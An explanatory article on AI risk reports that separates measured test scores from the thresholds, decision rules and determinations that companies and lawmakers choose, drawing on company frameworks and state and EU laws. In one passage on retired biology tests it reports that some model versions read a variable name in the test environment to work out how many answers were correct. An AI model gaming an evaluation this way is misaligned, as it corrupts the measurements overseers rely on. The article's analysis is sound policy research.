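# Separating measured quantities from policy-chosen thresholds in AI risk reporting

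## What an AI risk report measures and what it decides

In an AI risk report, a developer or an outside assessor states how dangerous certain AI models are, and why. Most of these reports concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) and a fairly short list of severe harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. The reports contain both test results and statements that a model has or has not reached some threshold. A company may release a model, hold it back, or add safeguards based on such a statement.

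Developers publish most of these reports under policies they wrote themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). A policy that links thresholds to safeguards in this way is called a frontier safety framework. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now has one, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The reports go by several names. Anthropic chose "risk report" for a 2025 pilot because it wanted to describe the existing level of risk rather than argue that it had achieved a level fixed beforehand.

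Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also write risk reports. METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It also reviews the companies' own reports, on terms that vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR. Anthropic held the right to veto or redact that review, but redacted nothing.

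California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and it empowers government bodies to check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning: lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and better evidence eases both problems. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

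### One sentence in four pieces

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) says of three new models, "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." A statement like this has four parts, and only one of them is a measurement, though the whole sentence reads like one.

A **measured quantity** is a value obtained by test or observation and reported with its method and uncertainty. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests, and none of 13 from start to finish in a newer set. Such claims can be false, because the graders may have made mistakes or the answers may have appeared in the model's training data. Another team could repeat the tests and get different counts.

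A **threshold** is a value or description, chosen in advance, at which a duty, safeguard or decision takes effect. Google's cybersecurity threshold, for example, is a description that a model meets if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". No experiment could show this threshold to be false, because it is not a claim about the world. But it could be a bad choice if it is too high to bring in safeguards in time, too low to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, or too vague to apply. The reasons for choosing a threshold can include factual claims, which evidence can contradict. If a company sets a threshold at 60% because it believes that a model scoring less cannot help a novice, evidence against that belief is a reason to move the threshold.

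The **decision rule** sets out how to compare the measurement with the threshold, including how to treat uncertainty and missing evidence. Google allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. The decision rule is also a choice, and it need not involve arithmetic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that has no fixed set of metrics and relies on "expert deliberation".

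The **determination** is the final statement about whether a model has reached a threshold. Its truth depends on the particular threshold and rule used, and it can be false if the measurement was wrong or someone misapplied the rule. In cybersecurity, for example, Google's determination was "CCL not reached", where CCL stands for Critical Capability Level, Google's name for its main thresholds. The same result met a separate alert threshold, which Google uses to flag that a model may reach the main one before the next assessment. Both determinations can be correct because they use different thresholds. Google's summary table doesn't show how many of the 13 unsolved challenges the model would have had to solve to change the CCL determination.

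### A worked example: 124 tasks out of 200

A hypothetical company tests a model on 200 tasks, and the model solves 124 of them, or 62%. The tasks are a sample from a much larger pool, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. By the usual formula, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is therefore about 55% to 69%, which includes the company's cutoff of 60%.

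Whether the company reports that the model has reached the threshold of 60 depends on which figure it compares with the threshold. If it uses the point estimate of 62, it will report that the model has reached the threshold. If it requires the lower end of the interval, 55, to clear the threshold, it will report that the model has not been shown to reach it. If it uses the upper end, 69, it will report that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

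| Decision rule | Cutoff 50% | Cutoff 60% | Cutoff 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate decides | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Lower bound must clear the line | Reached | Not shown | Not reached |
| Upper bound decides | Reached | Cannot be ruled out | Not reached |

The choice of rule matters only when the cutoff falls inside the interval. It makes no difference at a cutoff of 50%, which is below the whole interval, or 75%, which is above it. More testing narrows the interval, but slowly. With 1,240 successes in 2,000 tasks, it would run from roughly 59.9% to 64.1%, which still just includes 60%.

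"Not shown" and "cannot be ruled out" describe the same evidence. The lower-bound rule requires safeguards only once the company has good evidence of danger, while the upper-bound rule requires them until it has good evidence that the danger is absent. The choice between these rules is a matter of policy and cannot be derived from statistics. Neither can the 95% confidence level, which is a convention. A company that wanted more confidence would get a wider interval and more cases in the middle column.

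Raising the cutoff from 50% to 75% changes the determination from "reached" to "not reached" even though the model is the same. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds that have changed since the company's previous report, for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing determinations across successive reports has to check whether a difference comes from the model or the threshold.

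Companies sometimes report only an upper bound, saying they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and further evidence can then point either way. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but later analysis persuaded the company that it had not. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, the date of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had run more evaluations and believed that the model met the threshold. OpenAI also wrote that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, which describes a decision about safeguards and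 does not by itself show what the tests found.

Much of the real evidence is also harder to interpret than this example. If a model solves 199 of 200 tasks, the test can no longer measure further improvement, and a low cutoff stops being informative. Anthropic had this problem with an unreleased system, Model 2. According to Axios, the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability. Earlier in the year, it had faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had based its determination primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Such a survey still produces a measured quantity, with a method and considerable uncertainty. But the rule that turns 16 people's answers into "not reached" is much harder to guess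 than a rule for 200 graded tasks, so it is more important to state it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. The score of 124 out of 200 against a cutoff of 60% does not meet that standard until someone states the decision rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

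### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The cutoffs in AI policy come in three main kinds, which differ in what someone has to measure.

A risk threshold is a limit expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that, under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

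A capability threshold is a statement of what a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and classifies general-purpose models above it as posing systemic risk.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk, because a model that cannot help with an attack adds little to the attack's likelihood. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is the hardest. A developer can count training operations, and even forecast them before training starts. It can test capabilities with some effort, but it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe only very roughly. But a compute threshold misses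 small models that efficient methods have made dangerous and catches large ones that are harmless. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, or how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from harm. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to the harm. It would use the map to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed the risk threshold, and make that level the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capability threshold, with compute used only as a first filter for AI models that deserve a closer look. The risk model is the weakest part of this approach. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could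 lead to disaster, without asking how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same criticism. Google did not try to quantify the risk from AI research capabilities because it considered the scenarios too abstract and uncertain. It instead set its thresholds where, "in a holistic sense", stronger safeguards seemed necessary.

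Threshold names can mislead. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Because capability is only a proxy for risk, a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR took roughly this view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

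### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, while risk management means deciding what to do about it. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council formalised this division. International standards use "risk management" for the whole cycle, but they keep the same division. Ziosi and colleagues describe a sequence in which an organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses likelihood and severity, and only then compares the results with the criteria.

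Companies have strong incentives to find the risk acceptable once the results are in. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the threshold in advance leaves less room for this, but they concede that it also gives a company more reason to bias its risk estimate downwards. That incentive is one argument for having outsiders check the estimate.

Setting a risk threshold takes more than assessment, because someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do this, and in aviation a regulator does set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers often measure the risk, set the threshold and decide on release themselves. Google, for example, reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its Critical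 Capability Levels and, in line with its own acceptance criteria, deemed the model acceptable for deployment. Anthropic's February 2026 report discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, then puts the "overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination" under a single closing heading.

When the same people measure a model's risk and choose the threshold, they can easily present the threshold as a finding. The sentence "Testing showed that the model is below the dangerous level" does this, because testing produced only a score and someone chose the level. Numbers make this mistake easier. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, describes thresholds as answers to the question of how safe is safe enough, and says they depend heavily on value judgements that a probability can conceal. OpenAI is more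 candid in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A footnote defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI writes there of "choosing to set a high bar", so readers who find the bar too high can see that OpenAI chose it.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss the whole report as the company's opinion because nobody has justified the 60% cutoff. The model solved 124 tasks regardless of where the cutoff is set, and a critic who would prefer 50% needs that number to argue that the model is past it. Measurement also contains value judgements, starting with the choice of tasks, but they do not make the result arbitrary, because testers can disclose them and others can vary them. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it tests capabilities at the models' maximum reasoning effort, to get an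 upper bound, and everyday safety at the lowest settings in deployment. Another tester with access to the models can change the setting, rerun the tasks and see how far the score moves.

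## Finding the cutoffs in company safety frameworks

Anyone arguing for a stricter threshold first has to find the current one, which companies rarely state in one place. The frontier safety framework usually gives the general description, and a footnote may add a quantity that narrows it. The score that counts as a warning often appears only in the system card, the document of test results that a company publishes with a new model. A reader can find most of the cutoffs by marking every word or figure that, if changed, could change the determination for the same model. For each cutoff, it then helps to look up which test result would count as reaching it, who decides, and what reason the company has published for the cutoff.

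### Marking up a threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The cutoff is the word "significantly", which Anthropic does not quantify.

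The other threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if the model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Four footnotes narrow the wording.

| Phrase in the threshold | What Anthropic's footnote adds |
|---|---|
| Potential for "catastrophic harm" | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| "Well-resourced team" | For example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programmes |
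| "Otherwise" | For example, with access only to the best AI models of 2023 |
| "Small number" of specialists | For example, hundreds |

Somebody chose each of these cutoffs. Changing 2023 to 2026 in the third row would make Anthropic's threshold much harder to reach, because the imaginary team would already have the help of recent models. Anthropic doesn't footnote the central phrase, "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, or name a test result that would satisfy it. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and concedes that actors may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The difficulty of specifying evaluations explains why Anthropic names no test, but not why it set the threshold where it did.

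Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards and must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. The same two people can therefore propose a threshold's wording and later decide whether a model meets it.

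### Most thresholds are verbal

OpenAI's comparable threshold, High, covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help novices would otherwise have, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, nearly all the help a chatbot can give counts as counterfactual. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole production process without a human.

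OpenAI publishes a reason for each threshold. The reason for the High threshold in biology and chemistry is that terror attacks by non-state groups would become much more likely and frequent. This explains why the company watches for whether a model helps novices, but not how much help is "meaningful". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

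Google's cybersecurity threshold, which uses the phrase "at severe scale", is also defined in words rather than numbers, as was the top threshold in Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*. A model met Meta's threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company had identified. The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what other tools can do, so a model could fall below the threshold because a competitor had released something similar.

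METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers with capability thresholds, including all four of these companies. Two others on the list, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which METR found unusual. Some thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research also include numbers. Anthropic refers to a doubling in the rate of progress. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI argues that progress this fast could outrun its oversight, but doesn't explain why it chose a fifth rather than a third or a tenth.

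### Numbers that serve as alarms

OpenAI defines its actual thresholds in words, but it also sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached an actual threshold. The Preparedness Framework doesn't give these scores. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework doesn't go into the details of the capability tests at all. The scores are in the system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives four for the High threshold in biology.

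| Test | Source of the cutoff | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

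OpenAI counted three of the four cutoffs as passed and decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, though further laboratory studies might reverse that decision. Whether Astra passed the test of hands-on knowledge depends on how refusals are scored. It refused many of the questions, and its score is well below 80% unless refusals count as successes. OpenAI counts them that way because a model trained to decline dangerous questions may have more knowledge than its answers show. This is a sensible way to get an upper bound, but without it Astra would have passed only two of the four cutoffs, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether two would have been enough.

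The 80th percentile cutoff is a choice applied to the experts' measured scores. In the virology test, the average expert scored 22.1%, so a cutoff at the average would have been nine points lower. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile also depends on the results of one or two people near the top of the group.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI uses four tests, one existing and three new, in which the model has to predict laboratory results such as the effect of a change to a protein. OpenAI says that setting cutoffs for the new tests is "difficult" and describes them as preliminary. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus an empirical baseline in one case. The cutoff for the existing test is based on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. Astra missed all four cutoffs, coming closest on the existing test, where it scored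 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI discloses more than most companies about where its cutoffs came from, but it doesn't report how far apart the 14 experts were. Readers would need that to know whether the cutoffs for the new tests reflect a consensus or the middle of a wide spread.

OpenAI retired two older tests whose cutoffs came from a similar survey of 20 experts. In one of them, some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct. Their scores therefore no longer measured the capability, so the cutoff was not useful even though it was well documented.

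OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains how the company interprets such scores. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Indicative thresholds therefore serve as warnings, much like the alert threshold that Google sets below its Critical Capability Levels. When a system card reports that a model "exceeded the threshold", it may mean an indicative threshold or the capability threshold itself, so it helps to check which. Sometimes the threshold's value is not given. For example, Astra scored 78.05% on finding bugs in real OpenAI research experiments, and the accompanying text places this below the indicative threshold for High without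 stating what that threshold is.

Anthropic once published something closer to a numerical threshold for risk. In 2025 it ran trials in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with one of its models too. It divided the average score of the group with the model by that of the internet-only group. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as a minimal increase in risk and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant one. The measured ratio was about 2.5.

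The model was on the safe side of that scale, but Anthropic released it under the stricter ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold. The ratio was one piece of evidence in a wider judgement, even though it looked like a pass mark. The July 2026 policy has no such ratio in its weapons thresholds. In that policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and leaves the evidence about capabilities to its risk reports.

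### How OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. After only a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI had earlier said that it could not rule this level out, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The key words are "many", "without human intervention" and "hardened", which means that the makers have added strong defences.

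Some of what OpenAI measured was easy to count. Astra scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because old flaws could have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unreported flaws.

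The evidence that most closely matched the threshold's wording came from a test in which experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public release's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to break out of the official version. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

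Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These measurements don't establish how many systems count as "many", or whether the browser and the kernel were hardened in the same sense as Irregular's toughest targets. The system card gives no cutoff score for any of the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI wrote that its investigation "all together" had led it to its conclusion. This fits its framework, in which determinations reflect "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence.

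Two working attacks on heavily defended software are strong evidence, and if OpenAI erred, it probably erred on the side of caution. But because "many" isn't a number, anyone who disagreed, in either direction, would have to argue about what the word means.

### Labels for the overall risk

Risk reports also sum up their findings in words. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates risks with labels such as "very low" and "low", but Anthropic's policy doesn't define a scale for these labels or tie any of them to a probability. The policy requires an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk.

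The severity of the harm has no figure either. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with numerical legal definitions in other documents. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a hundred thousand, and nothing in the policy would show that either is wrong. It is also hard to tell what new evidence would raise a risk from "very low" to "low".

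OpenAI defines severity with numbers, but the numbers differ between two of its documents. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths, while the one in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also calls OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers "measurable thresholds", but defines them with descriptions such as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tests can inform a judgement about whether uplift is substantial, but they can't measure it until someone decides how much uplift counts as substantial.

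In 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. One of the most common failings was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. The scores also depend on the graders' own choices of criteria and scoring method. A low score shows that a company has explained little by that standard, but its thresholds could still be reasonable.

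### When a threshold moves

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In its online update log, Anthropic (2026) explains only that the new wording should "better track the threat model of concern". The entry gives no example of a model that would have been misclassified under the old wording.

An earlier threshold, added by Anthropic in March 2025, covered models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The current threshold covers models that can stand in for a rare specialist. It is hard to say which is stricter. A model that made a team much faster without replacing its leading expert might meet the earlier threshold but not the current one. But the current threshold applies to any well-resourced team, whether or not a state is behind it.

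One objection is that a threshold can't restrain a company that redraws it whenever its models get close, and the timing of Anthropic's policy changes gives this some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and by July it had revised the replacement four times.

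The rewrite also changed what follows from crossing a threshold, which a reader who compared only the wording of the thresholds would miss. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy recommends the most demanding safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

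The reply to the complaint is that keeping a threshold nobody can apply doesn't make anyone safer, and there is also evidence that the early thresholds were badly drawn. The February version described a threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, which are quite different, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the former. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a safety buffer to cover a sixfold scale-up between tests. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not confidently make the predictions this required.

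Both points can be true of the same revision. The most useful evidence would be a determination for the current model under both the old and new wording. If the two determinations agree, the rewording did not change the result for that model. Anthropic publishes past versions of its framework, with marked-up changes for most of the recent ones, so an outsider can at least attempt the comparison.

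OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a threshold can stay the same while the response to reaching it remains undecided. The wording of the Critical cybersecurity threshold was the same in September 2026 as in April 2025. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached this level, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

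OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, still described the update as forthcoming. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks, largely in response to a separate security incident, and was continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On September 1 it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Whether these steps amounted to the promised halt depends on when the safeguards counted as "specified", and the 2025 framework has no test for that. Four weeks later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

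## Finding the cutoffs in AI laws

Laws on frontier AI contain more numbers than company frameworks do, partly because a company has to be able to tell whether a law applies to it. The numbers are usually in the definitions, but the reasons for them are harder to find. In the EU, they may be in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a law, or in the impact assessment that accompanies a proposal. In American states, they may be in committee analyses of a bill, or in an earlier law or order with the same figure. For most of the numbers below, these documents explain why lawmakers wanted a threshold but not why they chose its exact level.

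### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet this condition. The presumption is a decision rule that puts the burden of argument on the developer, who can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

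Recital 111 justifies using compute on the grounds that it was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act took effect. The recital calls for an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but it doesn't explain why that threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment doesn't explain it either, because negotiators only added the compute threshold in 2023. The Commission came closest to giving a reason in a set of questions and answers it published in December 2023. It said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission's explanation shows which models the threshold was meant to catch in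 2023, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The guidelines partly explain this figure as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. Another recital in the AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters as general, but gives no reason for that number. The Commission's consultation draft, three months earlier, had used 10<sup>22</sup>.

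None of these numbers limits how much risk a covered model may pose. Companies set that limit themselves under the Code of Practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also has to describe and justify how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, although the Act does not justify its own number. OpenAI probably calls its cybersecurity tiers "measurable" because the Code uses that word, even though it defines them only in words.

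### California's compute, revenue and harm figures

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53 (2025), has separate numbers for the model, the company and the harm.

| What the number defines | Cutoff in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "Frontier model" | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations |
| "Large frontier developer" | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates |
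| "Catastrophic risk" | One incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property |

The compute figure is older than the bill. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". This threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department defined something better, and the order gave no reason for the level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same number and phrase also appeared in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill also required a training cost above $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, and covered versions fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> further operations.

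The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists SB 1047 among the new bill's inspirations, along with the EU's AI Act and a report by a working group that Newsom had convened. The closest thing to a reason for 10<sup>26</sup> is a statement by the bill's author, in an analysis published by the California Legislature, that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This suggests that they can afford to comply, and perhaps that their models are among the most capable, but it doesn't connect 10<sup>26</sup> with any particular harm.

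Secondary documents can also misstate the figure's unit, so it should be checked before copying. The committee's SB 53 analysis describes the SB 1047 threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> operations "per second", which is a speed, but the thresholds in the laws are for total operations in training.

The revenue threshold has the clearest history. It was $100 million in an earlier version, and the committee lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The public record therefore shows that the figure was a political compromise. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but does not have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to write one, but a poor guide to danger,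 since a start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train a very capable model.

The casualty figure also changed. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives it as more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion for damage. The later analysis attributes the choice of incidents covered, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, to the working group's advice to focus on dangers that earlier technologies did not pose, but it doesn't explain why the figure fell from 100 to 50. Its synopsis also shortens the definition to "more than 50 deaths", although 51 serious injuries would be enough under the statute.

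The definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to harm on this scale, but the statute doesn't specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. The figure of 50 people therefore identifies which disasters companies should plan for, without limiting how likely those disasters may be. Companies also choose their own capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework. The law sets no standard for that justification, so one as brief as Anthropic's for rewording its weapons threshold in May 2026 might be enough.

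### How New York and Illinois got the same numbers

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, used different cutoffs. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

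In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amendment that takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue threshold identical to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also uses California's cutoffs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 50 people and $1 billion. Its definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation, so a cheap model that has learned much of what a large one can do may fall outside the law.

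Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same 50-person figure. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York.

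Copying is useful because a developer that works in all three states can apply one test to decide whether it is covered. But the agreement between the laws adds no evidence that 10<sup>26</sup> or 50 is the right number, because the three legislatures did not choose these figures independently. The laws differ more in what they require. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Of the three, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

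### Choosing the proxy and choosing the level

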